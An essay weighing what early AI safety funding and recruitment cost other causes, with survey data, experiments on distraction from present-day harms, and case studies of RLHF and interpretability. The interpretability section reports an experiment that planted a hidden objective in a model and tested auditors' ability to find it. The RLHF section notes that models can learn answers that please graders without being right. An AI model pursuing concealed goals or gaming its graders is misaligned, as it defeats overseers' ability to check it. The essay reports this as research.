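As with money, biosecurity is the cause most likely to have lost people to AI safety. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people who worked on risks to the long-term future or were considering it. A substantial fraction were undecided between several kinds of such work, mostly AI, biosecurity and building up the movement itself. Elsey and Moss report that half of respondents to the 2022 *EA Survey* rated biosecurity a near-top priority, though far fewer rated it the top priority than chose AI or global poverty. If people's favourite cause disappeared, they would be most likely to move to one they ranked just below it.

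### People who changed their minds

The 2019 survey contains the best evidence for the critics. Of the 1,944 people who answered Rethink Charity's question about changing causes, 42% said they now gave priority to a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined the movement. Among the 784 who described their original cause, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change. When they had to choose a single broad cause, just over half of those who had switched chose the long-term future, a category that covers AI, pandemics and nuclear war. These percentages imply that about a quarter of everyone who answered had moved away from global poverty.

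Few people moved away from AI. *Have EA priorities changed over time* compared the same people's answers in earlier surveys and found that 19.6% had raised AI to a top or near-top cause, while 3.8% had lowered it from that level. The exact percentages fit a sample of 184, which would mean that 36 people raised it and 7 lowered it.

These surveys measured opinions, and people can change their opinions without changing jobs. A student who joined the movement out of concern about poverty and came to care more about AI at 21 would not have left a job working on poverty. Such cases were probably common, since the people who switched were about four years younger than those who didn't. Some of the others who switched were donors who had never worked for a charity. The surveys also missed people who had already left the movement, including those who left because its members talked so much about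 AI.

Roughly 60 of about 200 early safety researchers may once have put global poverty first. This estimate assumes that their histories resembled those of 2019 respondents who chose the long-term future, 55% of whom had changed cause since joining effective altruism. It also assumes that 57% of those who changed came from global poverty, as among switchers in general. The true number is probably lower, because many of the first researchers came from circles that were discussing AI risk before effective altruism existed. Only some of the 60 would have worked on poverty rather than donating to poverty charities. Even 20 or 30 able people would have been a real gain for a handful of small charities, but they would have been a very small part of global health.

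Open Philanthropy's survey covered people closer to the research itself. The organisation and its advisers invited 242 people whose careers they thought would do a great deal of good. Open Philanthropy offered each of them $200 to complete a questionnaire that took around three hours, and 217 replied. The response rate of about 90% rules out much bias from people who didn't answer, but it doesn't reduce any bias in who was invited. Some of the advisers also worked for organisations that the survey asked about.

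Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that respondents first came across effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20. Most therefore had no career to abandon, and the loss to other priorities was the work these students would otherwise have gone on to do. Student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, whose graduates have many well-paid options, accounted for roughly half of the influence that respondents attributed to all local and university groups.

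The works of Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were among the strongest influences. Singer is a philosopher best known for arguing that rich people should give to the poor, so his influence fits the picture of people who arrived out of concern about poverty and then moved on. But Rose acknowledges that the survey mostly recorded success stories. It provides little information about people who started towards this work and dropped out, or about those whom the ideas put off.

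### What the job would have been

Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a recent recruit, Matthew Khoriaty, who turned down a software engineering job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for a safety fellowship at a third of the salary. His choice took no labour away from a charity. Amazon could hire somebody else, and he bore most of the cost himself.

His case is from 2026, but at least some early recruits had similar alternatives. At the 2015 conference, Dylan Matthews met one recruit who was a programmer at PayPal and moved into safety full-time only later.

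Software engineers can also help health charities by donating. In its early years effective altruism was known for "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. If all 200 early researchers would otherwise have earned $200,000 a year and given a tenth of it to malaria charities, those charities would have lost $4 million a year, or under 1% of the $595 million that GiveWell raised in 2021. If they had all given half, as a few of the most committed donors do, the loss would have been $20 million, or about 3%. Both figures are rough upper limits and far too high as estimates, because many of the 200 would have earned less and most would probably not have given to health at all.

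When researchers went into AI safety instead of joining an AI company, their absence from the company slowed AI development slightly, if it had any effect. Timnit Gebru and others who think the companies are building too fast should count that as a benefit. However, some safety-minded people went on to build AI companies themselves, which sped up development.

Other causes lost the most when people left important jobs in them, and the clearest example is Holden Karnofsky's move from GiveWell to Open Philanthropy. GiveWell kept its other executive director and raised far more money after he left. It might have grown faster if Karnofsky had stayed, or it might have had less money to direct, since his work at Open Philanthropy also supported GiveWell's recommendations.

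How much an employer loses depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work. Suppose a malaria charity's best applicant joins a safety institute instead. If she would have achieved 100 units of good in the post and the runner-up achieves 90, the charity loses 10 units. The runner-up's former employer may lose something too. The total loss is likely to be modest for an ordinary post with many qualified applicants, but it could be close to 100 units if the charity would never have existed without that applicant.

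A recruit also adds little to safety research if the institute could have hired someone nearly as good. In 2015, when perhaps 30 people worked in the field, there was often no second choice, so an early researcher was probably much harder to replace at a safety institute than at a software company. Many safety fellowships now accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and the next person on the list is likely to be almost as good, but experienced researchers who can supervise others are still scarce.

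### The influence of 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours did more than any other organisation to tell effective altruists which careers to choose. It was recommending work on AI risk years before ChatGPT, and in 2022 Gebru objected to its career rankings, among other things. Moss reports that 50.7% of respondents to the 2020 EA Survey said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved in the movement. It was also among the strongest influences in Open Philanthropy's survey.

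People who had dealt with 80,000 Hours were more likely to favour AI. In 2019, according to Rethink Charity, those who had entered the movement through 80,000 Hours had 1.9 times the odds of other respondents of giving AI a higher rating. Those who had received its coaching were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future as their single cause (confidence interval 7 to 23 points). These comparisons allow for differences such as age and membership of other groups. But people already interested in AI were more likely to seek out advisers who recommended it, and the advisers could choose whom to coach. The 15 points therefore partly reflect who received coaching, and the effect of the advice itself could be much smaller.

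Critics argue that the advice deprived other causes of able people. The movement's main career service told students who might have gone into development economics that AI mattered more. Some also argue that the emphasis on AI drove away people who would have joined because they cared about poverty or animals. Surveys of the movement's members would miss these people because they never joined. Rethink Charity mentions that Singer had recently warned against making existential risk the movement's public face because he feared it would narrow the movement's appeal.

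Defenders reply that the advice also brought in people who would otherwise have joined no cause. Moss points out that 80,000 Hours introduced people to effective altruism in general and kept them involved, and that people who prioritized other causes also reported these benefits. On this view, a charity fighting poverty may have gained staff and donors from a service that ranked AI above poverty. Jeff Kaufman similarly argues that the movement enlarged the pool of people trying to do good.

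Elsey and Moss tested part of this reply by surveying about 600 people from December 2023 to January 2024. They asked participants whether they would have become involved if the movement had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. About 57% thought they probably would have, and 31.5% thought they probably would not. Not all participants answered every question.

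If early safety researchers were like these respondents, AI brought roughly a third of them into the movement, so other causes could not have lost those people to AI safety. More than half would have joined anyway, and any of them might have worked on something else. But the published figures don't separate people who joined because of AI from those who joined because of poverty or animals, and the respondents were guessing what they would have done. Joining the movement is also a much smaller step than working for one of its causes.

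In 2025, 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to helping people make the arrival of very powerful AI go well. A student who prefers global health can now expect less help from it, so the complaint that AI safety takes talent from other priorities is more plausible today than in 2015, when 80,000 Hours advised on a wider range of careers. The early researchers entered the field before this change, so it could not have influenced their choice.

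### The question nobody asked

MATS, a training programme that has paired newcomers with experienced safety researchers since 2021, reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded safety organisations. A comparison of several programmes also found a rate of about 80%, although its compiler doubted the figure's reliability. Almost all of these people entered the field after the early period. The figures also cover only people who got a place, so they don't show how many would have gone into safety work anyway. Data on similar applicants who didn't get a place would help to estimate that.

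Before making any decisions, the programmes could ask every applicant, "If you don't get this place, what job do you expect to have a year from now, and how much will you give to charity?" A year later, they could check what the successful applicants and those who narrowly missed out had done. Reviewers have little time for each application, so chance decides many of the close cases, which makes the comparison between the two groups fairer.

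It is too late to do this for people who entered the field before 2022, but most of them are still easy to find. A useful survey would ask which other jobs they applied for in the year they started, and whether they had a written offer for any of those jobs. People tend to remember the past in ways that suit their later choices, but they would be unlikely to misremember a written offer from, say, Google or a malaria charity.

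## What experiments and attention data show about distraction from present-day harms

Critics who say AI safety distracts from present-day harms mostly mean that it draws attention away from them, and attention is harder to measure than grants or jobs. The complaint is older than ChatGPT, but it became a loud public dispute only in the spring of 2023, and nearly all the evidence dates from then or later. The evidence therefore tests the claim for a period when warnings of extinction were on front pages, rather than for the years before 2022, when far fewer people heard them.

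### What the critics argued

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Over the next eleven weeks, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine for shutting AI development down, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement signed by leading scientists and company heads. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

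That June, a Nature editorial compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand". Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of a Cambridge centre for existential risk, objected to the phrase in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023). He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. He may be right about how much attention extreme risks deserve, but his principle doesn't show whether they took that attention from anything else.

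Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, made this argument in a speech in Berlin the same month. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized—it’s worse than that*, reported her view that talk of superintelligence diverts attention from bias, disinformation and the scanning of private messages. She later told the art magazine springerin (2024) that such "ghost stories" advertise a technology only a handful of companies have. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* also includes the energy and water that large models consume among present-day harms. That October, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argued that prioritizing hypothetical harms over existing ones shifts both money and lawmakers' attention.

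*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gave the fullest account of how the distraction would work. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can't study every risk, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so public discussion converges on a few subjects. If extinction becomes one of them, it displaces another, which could be AI's effect on workers or privacy, biased decisions made by AI, or a problem outside AI, such as climate change.

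In the same essay, published in the magazine Noema in July 2023, Richards and colleagues warned that rules written for one risk can make another harder to address. Restricting the release of open-source models might keep a dangerous system off the internet, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Such a conflict would do harm even if everyone had unlimited attention. Richards and colleagues didn't want research on existential risk to stop, and they conceded that the subject draws policymakers to AI safety.

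Three of the four writers work at universities in Montreal, and the fourth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google. Nature's editors thought that fear of an all-powerful machine served technology companies, but the companies' interests evidently differ, since Agüera y Arcas and Nick Clegg of Meta both argued against that fear. Clegg said in November that speculative predictions should not crowd out nearer problems.

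### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the critics' case as a formal argument. Most of them are academic philosophers, but Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Their version has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI; technology executives come to dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves; AI companies steer public debate towards future risks; and politicians aim legislation at future systems.
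2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The first is that talk of extinction caused the four effects, and the second is that those effects drew attention away from present-day harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

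They rejected the causal link to investment. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both that rise and much of the alarm. They attributed the executives' prominence to the money and power they already had, and pointed out that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the risks of their products. They saw little sign that companies preferred to discuss the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically false pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes that year and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

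Their point about ChatGPT is strong because it applies to almost every before-and-after comparison since 2022. The California example is weaker. The critics' complaint is that time is scarce, and a legislature that works on a bill for months has used that time whether or not the governor signs it.

The formal argument also leaves out the limit on attention, which was central to the Noema essay. A simpler version would be that people who make decisions about AI have limited time for it, and warnings of extinction took some of the time that would otherwise have gone to present-day harms. The displacement share is again the portion of the time spent on those warnings that would have gone to present-day harms. It is low if the time came from subjects outside AI, or if the warnings led officials to spend more time on AI overall.

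Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accepted there could be some trade-offs. They relied heavily on one observational study from 2023, so their conclusion and that study are not independent evidence.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on individual readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples by gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

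Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A fourth group, the control, read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

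Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In February they rated only AI's capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table gives their estimates of the effect of reading about existential risk.

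| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
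| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck.

Reading about extinction made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing it. It didn't consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. Six of the seven estimates for those harms are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. In the June experiment, all the groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing the immediate ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

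The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. After adjustment, the P value for that drop was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The June experiment, which had more participants and more statements for each to rate, showed a rise of 0.11 points. The unadjusted P value for that rise, 0.45, implies a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4. A drop as large as May's is therefore unlikely among Americans, but a small one is still possible. Half of May's participants were British, so a difference between the two countries might also explain part of the gap between the May and June results.

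These ratings are an imperfect measure of distraction because participants didn't have to choose between dangers and could give every one a 10. The control group, which read nothing, is also a problem, because a newspaper that prints a story about extinction may leave out one about bias. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms would have come closer to that choice.

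Some readers have concluded more from these experiments than the results can support. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* presents them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Emma Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present ones.

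### Which messages move people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made people choose between messages about AI. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen times, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

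Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did best among people aged 18 to 24, among whom they came fourth of six.

The researchers, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, say early warnings of catastrophe moved them to act. They want the public to press for rules that would reduce both extreme and everyday risks, and they recommend building that pressure by campaigning on jobs and children. Safety campaigners who follow this advice will draw attention to present-day harms.

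A theme's score in this test depends on the other five, so the test can't show whether hearing about extinction makes a message about jobs less persuasive. But extinction's poor result counts against the idea that the subject grips the public so strongly that people forget everything else. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

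Meyer, by contrast, wrote in June 2023 that people trying to prevent doomsday dominated the public narrative about AI. He cited polls in which most Americans saw AI as an existential threat. Both observations could be correct if people agreed with the warnings when pollsters asked but rarely looked into the subject themselves.

### Editors, ministries and funders

An experiment on individual readers can't show what institutions do. Hoes and Gilardi chose which headlines each person read, whereas the critics object largely to how editors choose them. Institutions also have stricter limits on their attention than people do. A person can worry about both extinction and bias, but a parliamentary committee with one free morning has to choose which witnesses to hear.

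Institutions also don't have to follow public concern. People rank AI low among the problems they care about, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite political research in which elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues the public ranks low. A few persuasive advisers could therefore change what a ministry works on even if the average voter's view stayed the same. A foundation's priorities could change even more easily, because a handful of people set its budget.

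There is little evidence about editors. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares AI news from before and after ChatGPT's release, using software that identifies sentences describing a danger. The share of articles with at least one such sentence rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. But the software searches for words such as "risk", "harm" and "safe", so it counts a story about deepfakes the same way as one about extinction. The rise is compatible with distraction from present-day harms, but also with growing coverage of both kinds of danger. References to "AI risks" that didn't explain what the risks were also became more common, which would not have helped readers distinguish between the two.

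### Searches and followers

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher whose own work was closer to the safety side noticed that people kept asserting or denying the distraction claim without checking it. The researcher examined Google searches, Twitter followers, policies and foundation grants for work on present-day harms, and found that this grant funding had not collapsed. Swoboda and colleagues later relied on this study.

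The search analysis covers the period from January 2022 and tries to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI as a whole. This matters because GPT-4 made people search for everything to do with AI. In effect, the model is:

**interest in a topic = a × interest in existential risk + b × interest in AI generally + other influences**

A negative *a* means that interest in extinction reduced interest in the topic. The researcher estimated *a* for fourteen topics, people and organisations, measuring everything in standard deviations, which measure how much a series usually varies. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move a topic from an ordinary week, at the 50th percentile, to about the 62nd.

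Ten of the fourteen estimates can't be distinguished from zero. The estimate for copyright was −0.3 (95% interval −0.44 to −0.10), and the estimate for the Algorithmic Justice League was +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49). The estimate for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the extinction warnings, was +0.4. The researcher named copyright as the only present-day harm in which interest may have fallen, but the estimate for "AI ethics" was also negative, at −0.1, and its interval just excluded zero.

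Both negative estimates are for subjects, and both clearly positive ones are for critics or their organisations. Journalists covering the warnings often asked critics for a response, so people may have looked up Bender because of the argument about extinction. If so, her gain doesn't mean that the harms she studies got more attention. Searches for the subjects still rose after the warnings became prominent, by 1.3 standard deviations for copyright and 1.0 for AI ethics, but according to the model they would have risen more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

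The model is right only if the "other influences" on a topic are unrelated to interest in existential risk. A televised hearing on both extinction and copyright would break this assumption, as would any week when other news reduced attention to both subjects. The researcher acknowledged that such confounders probably existed and called the evidence weak. Searches for copyright are an especially poor measure because most of them may have nothing to do with AI.

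People who campaign on present-day harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before. Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump in followers around that time or soon after. These counts rule out a collapse of interest in the critics, but they don't show whether the new followers wanted to read about bias or follow the dispute over existential risk.

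### What governments did

Government documents are closer to what the critics had in mind, and those from the United States mostly count against the critics' argument. In October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the White House published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which set out non-binding principles on matters such as discrimination and privacy. President Biden's executive order on AI followed a year later, after the warnings had reached Washington. It covered the dangers of the most powerful models and also instructed federal agencies on bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Buolamwini, who was complaining that month about lost legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive".

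Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills between June and November 2023 on deepfakes, workers' rights, election interference and other near-term problems. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so this is weaker evidence than Biden's order. The order might have gone further on bias if fear of extinction had played no part in it, but nobody can observe that alternative. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, including its provisions on both kinds of risk.

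Evidence from Britain gives the critics more support. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered extreme dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said beforehand that they weren't playing down bias or misinformation, and that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle them.

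The three-to-one split shows the summit's priorities. It is less useful for measuring what present-day harms lost, because the summit was held out of worry about the most capable models, and without that worry there might have been no roundtables. Any loss was in the time of ministers and officials who spent months preparing for Bletchley and might have worked on other AI problems instead. No published record shows how they would have used that time.

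The government launched its AI Safety Institute at the same time and promised it would examine everything from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on the most serious risks, such as AI helping people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and added a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse.

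This is the clearest case of a public body dropping a present-day harm to concentrate on more serious ones, though it is less clear that fear of extinction was the reason. The institute also expanded its work on fraud and child abuse images, which are present-day harms too. The reference to free speech suggests that ministers also had politics in mind, since the new American administration was hostile to work on bias. Critics who had warned that a focus on "safety" would push out work on fairness were right about the outcome in this case, though perhaps not about the reason.

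### Two groups of researchers

Researchers' attention is better documented than officials' time. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched the proceedings of twelve AI conferences from 2020 to 2025 for papers on safety or ethics. They use "ethics" to mean work on fairness, accountability and other present-day concerns. They began with 102,329 papers, filtered them by keyword, and had a language model check the matches. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms, and 609 used both.

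Safety papers did not greatly outnumber ethics papers, at least over the whole period. The choice of conferences raised the ethics count, because two of the three specialist conferences in the sample are mainly for ethics research. The totals also don't show how many ethics papers there would have been if safety research had not grown.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. Among authors with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-author links were between members of the same group. A chain of five co-authors or fewer connected only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the authors' group labels at random.

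Other figures in the study make the division look less sharp. Just over half of the authors with two or more papers used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from the network's overall shape rather than the split.

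Co-authorship data can't show whether safety research drew people and resources away from fairness research. If the two groups have different training and collaborators, a safety researcher would be less likely to have worked on fairness otherwise, which suggests a low displacement share. But the groups can also compete for the same doctoral students and conference places without ever writing a paper together.

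A citation study might give better evidence by checking whether papers on algorithmic bias drew fewer citations than similar papers elsewhere in computer science once safety became popular. Nobody seems to have published one. Roytburg and Miller considered using citations but thought they were too noisy a measure of what researchers take from one another.

They also argue that the split has spread to policy, and that major international reports on AI safety, such as the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, largely neglect bias and fairness. That criticism is too strong, since the report has sections on bias, jobs, privacy, copyright and the environment.

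### The years before ChatGPT

People already worried about distraction in the early period. Hoes and Gilardi trace the concern to a 2016 *Nature* comment by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo about how misguided fears of AI divert resources. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, records the same concern before ChatGPT. One participant from the arts and humanities thought that the vivid stories in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark made superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this didn't make it the greatest risk. These sources show that people worried about distraction, but they don't measure whether it occurred.

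Two of the period's most important policy documents on AI suggest that early safety advocates drew little official attention away from present-day harms. The European Commission's proposed AI Act of April 2021 placed its strictest duties on uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Roytburg and Miller fault UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, adopted that November, for not engaging with long-term catastrophic risks at all.

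The later evidence supports the same conclusion indirectly. Warnings of extinction were far more prominent in 2023 than in 2015 or 2019, yet they had no clear effect on public concern about present-day harms, so the earlier warnings probably had less effect. This reasoning applies better to the public than to a small group such as the advisers to one foundation, who were reading about superintelligence long before it made the news.

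Early money may also have had a delayed effect. The Future of Life Institute and Yudkowsky's MIRI had both received grants well before 2022. If the warnings of 2023 took time from other problems, the early investment is partly responsible, as it is for any extra attention the warnings brought to AI's other harms. Its share of the responsibility is hard to estimate, because GPT-4 would have alarmed many people anyway and Hinton did not need a safety grant to be heard.

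## What early safety work produced and whether it would have happened anyway

Suppose early safety grants took some money from pandemic research and a few able recruits from health charities. Whether that was a bad trade depends on what the money and people achieved in AI safety. Nobody can measure how much risk safety research removed, because the catastrophe it aims to prevent has not happened. The usual substitute is a case study, in which researchers trace a result that matters today back to the people and money behind it, then ask who else would have produced it and when.

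How much credit early safety work deserves for a technique depends on how much later others would have found it. If a safety researcher published a technique in 2017 that a company would otherwise have found in 2019, the researcher made it available two years sooner. This is good if the technique prevents harm, but bad if it speeds up the development of a dangerous AI system.

Case studies tend to overstate what early support achieved. Working backwards from a success makes every grant along the way look essential, and people rarely write up the projects that failed.

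### Training on human judgments

RLHF, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, is the most widely used result of early safety work. When the forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* described the field soon after ChatGPT's release, all the leading AI companies were already using RLHF or a variant.

The people behind it came from the early safety community. Paul Christiano had worked on MIRI's mathematics and advised Open Philanthropy, and he was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when Filan (2021) interviewed him. The link to early grants is weaker, because OpenAI paid Christiano's salary and Open Philanthropy's $30 million was only part of OpenAI's budget.

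In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought human judgments were too expensive to train on. At OpenAI he considered testing the idea with feedback from an algorithm, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that a demonstration with real people would be more convincing. The first project went surprisingly well. An attempt with language models later in 2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up, and a larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed its first language model project in 2019.

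Christiano still defends the work. He thinks researchers learn more by building a simple method and watching it fail than by predicting its failures, and that more ambitious methods, such as debate, reuse parts of the simple one. In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. But he warns against counting every advance in RLHF as progress on safety. A model can learn to give wrong answers that look good to its judges, and people can't reliably judge the work of a system far more capable than they are.

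In a footnote added later, he also estimated the harm. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020 and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the effect was far larger. He replied that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that RLHF was almost the only thing separating it from GPT-3. Christiano answered that a version of GPT-3 trained to imitate good answers was only modestly worse than one trained with RLHF. He thought ChatGPT caused a stir because it was a chatbot that anyone could easily try, when few people had noticed how good the models already were. He thought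 somebody would soon have closed that gap between the models' ability and public awareness of it, probably when GPT-4 came out.

Richard Ngo, the researcher who accused Open Philanthropy of following prestige, has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. In *What just happened?* (2026), he sides with Habryka, citing an OpenAI test in which people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. The result is impressive but doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the small model had also learned from examples of good answers, while the ordinary GPT-3 used in OpenAI's headline comparison had not. Beth Barnes, who now runs the testing organisation METR, added that OpenAI had trained the model to please the same people who then graded it.

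The other dispute is over who would have done the work instead. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would obviously have done it or something equally good. That is plausible, since Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning. But Schulman had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Ngo remembers him presenting ChatGPT's direct predecessor as a safety project. At DeepMind, chief executive Demis Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, and Irving, who had moved from OpenAI, led the work there.

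Christiano was therefore probably replaceable, but mostly by other people who cared about safety. Without any of them, RLHF would still very likely have been developed, because academics had trained simple systems on human preferences years earlier and a chatbot that follows instructions is worth a lot of money. It seems more likely that RLHF would have arrived a year or two later than only a few days later.

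### Looking inside the network

Matthews credits Chris Olah with more or less founding mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network works by studying its parts. Early donors funded very little of this work, and Olah was already working at Google in 2015. Any credit the early safety community deserves is mainly for giving people like Olah a reason to choose the subject and colleagues who thought it was important.

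The work now has a practical use. In December 2026 Anthropic said that its interpretability tools feed monitors already in use but are not reliable enough to be a main defence. According to a commenter on Matthews's essay, Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, sees meaningful advances in the field but doubts that interpretability will solve the problem by itself.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic gives some indication of what interpretability tools add. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, as a customer would, failed. But one of the successful teams was not allowed to use the main interpretability tool, which splits a network's activity into separate features that people can try to name. That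 team found the objective by searching the training data. Interpretability was therefore one way, but not the only way, to find an objective that Anthropic had planted for the test.

Companies might have done this work anyway, since customers dislike buying systems they can't understand. Governments were interested too, and the defence research agency DARPA announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016. But most explainable AI work tried to explain single decisions to a user, which is easier but less useful for detecting a model that conceals its aims.

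One reader of Matthews's essay counted citations to recent interpretability papers by company. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had more than OpenAI, and all three were far ahead of everyone else. These companies sell similar products to similar customers, so commercial need alone doesn't explain the gap. The reader called the count crude, and company size could explain part of the difference, but the count fits the view that the people in charge mattered. Some kind of interpretability research would exist without the early safety community, but it would probably have started later and focused more on explaining loan decisions than on detecting deception.

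### Proofs about ideal reasoners

Agent foundations has produced theorems, and the one about cooperation between programs shows both the field's appeal and its distance from today's AI. Two programs play a game in which each gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each can read the other's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. The theorem shows that they cooperate, though one might expect them to get stuck waiting for each other.

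If two programs are each written to cooperate when they find a proof that both will cooperate, they do cooperate, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Löb proved that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a proof of it existed, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The formal system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

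Hardly anyone else was working on such problems with AI safety in mind, so early support probably made more difference to this research than to RLHF. But early support doesn't deserve all the credit. Game theorists had already studied programs that read one another's code. The paper on this theorem cites one person for its main result, and he calls the subject "extremely fun" and works on it because he loves it. He also doubts that it has much connection to the AI systems companies are now building.

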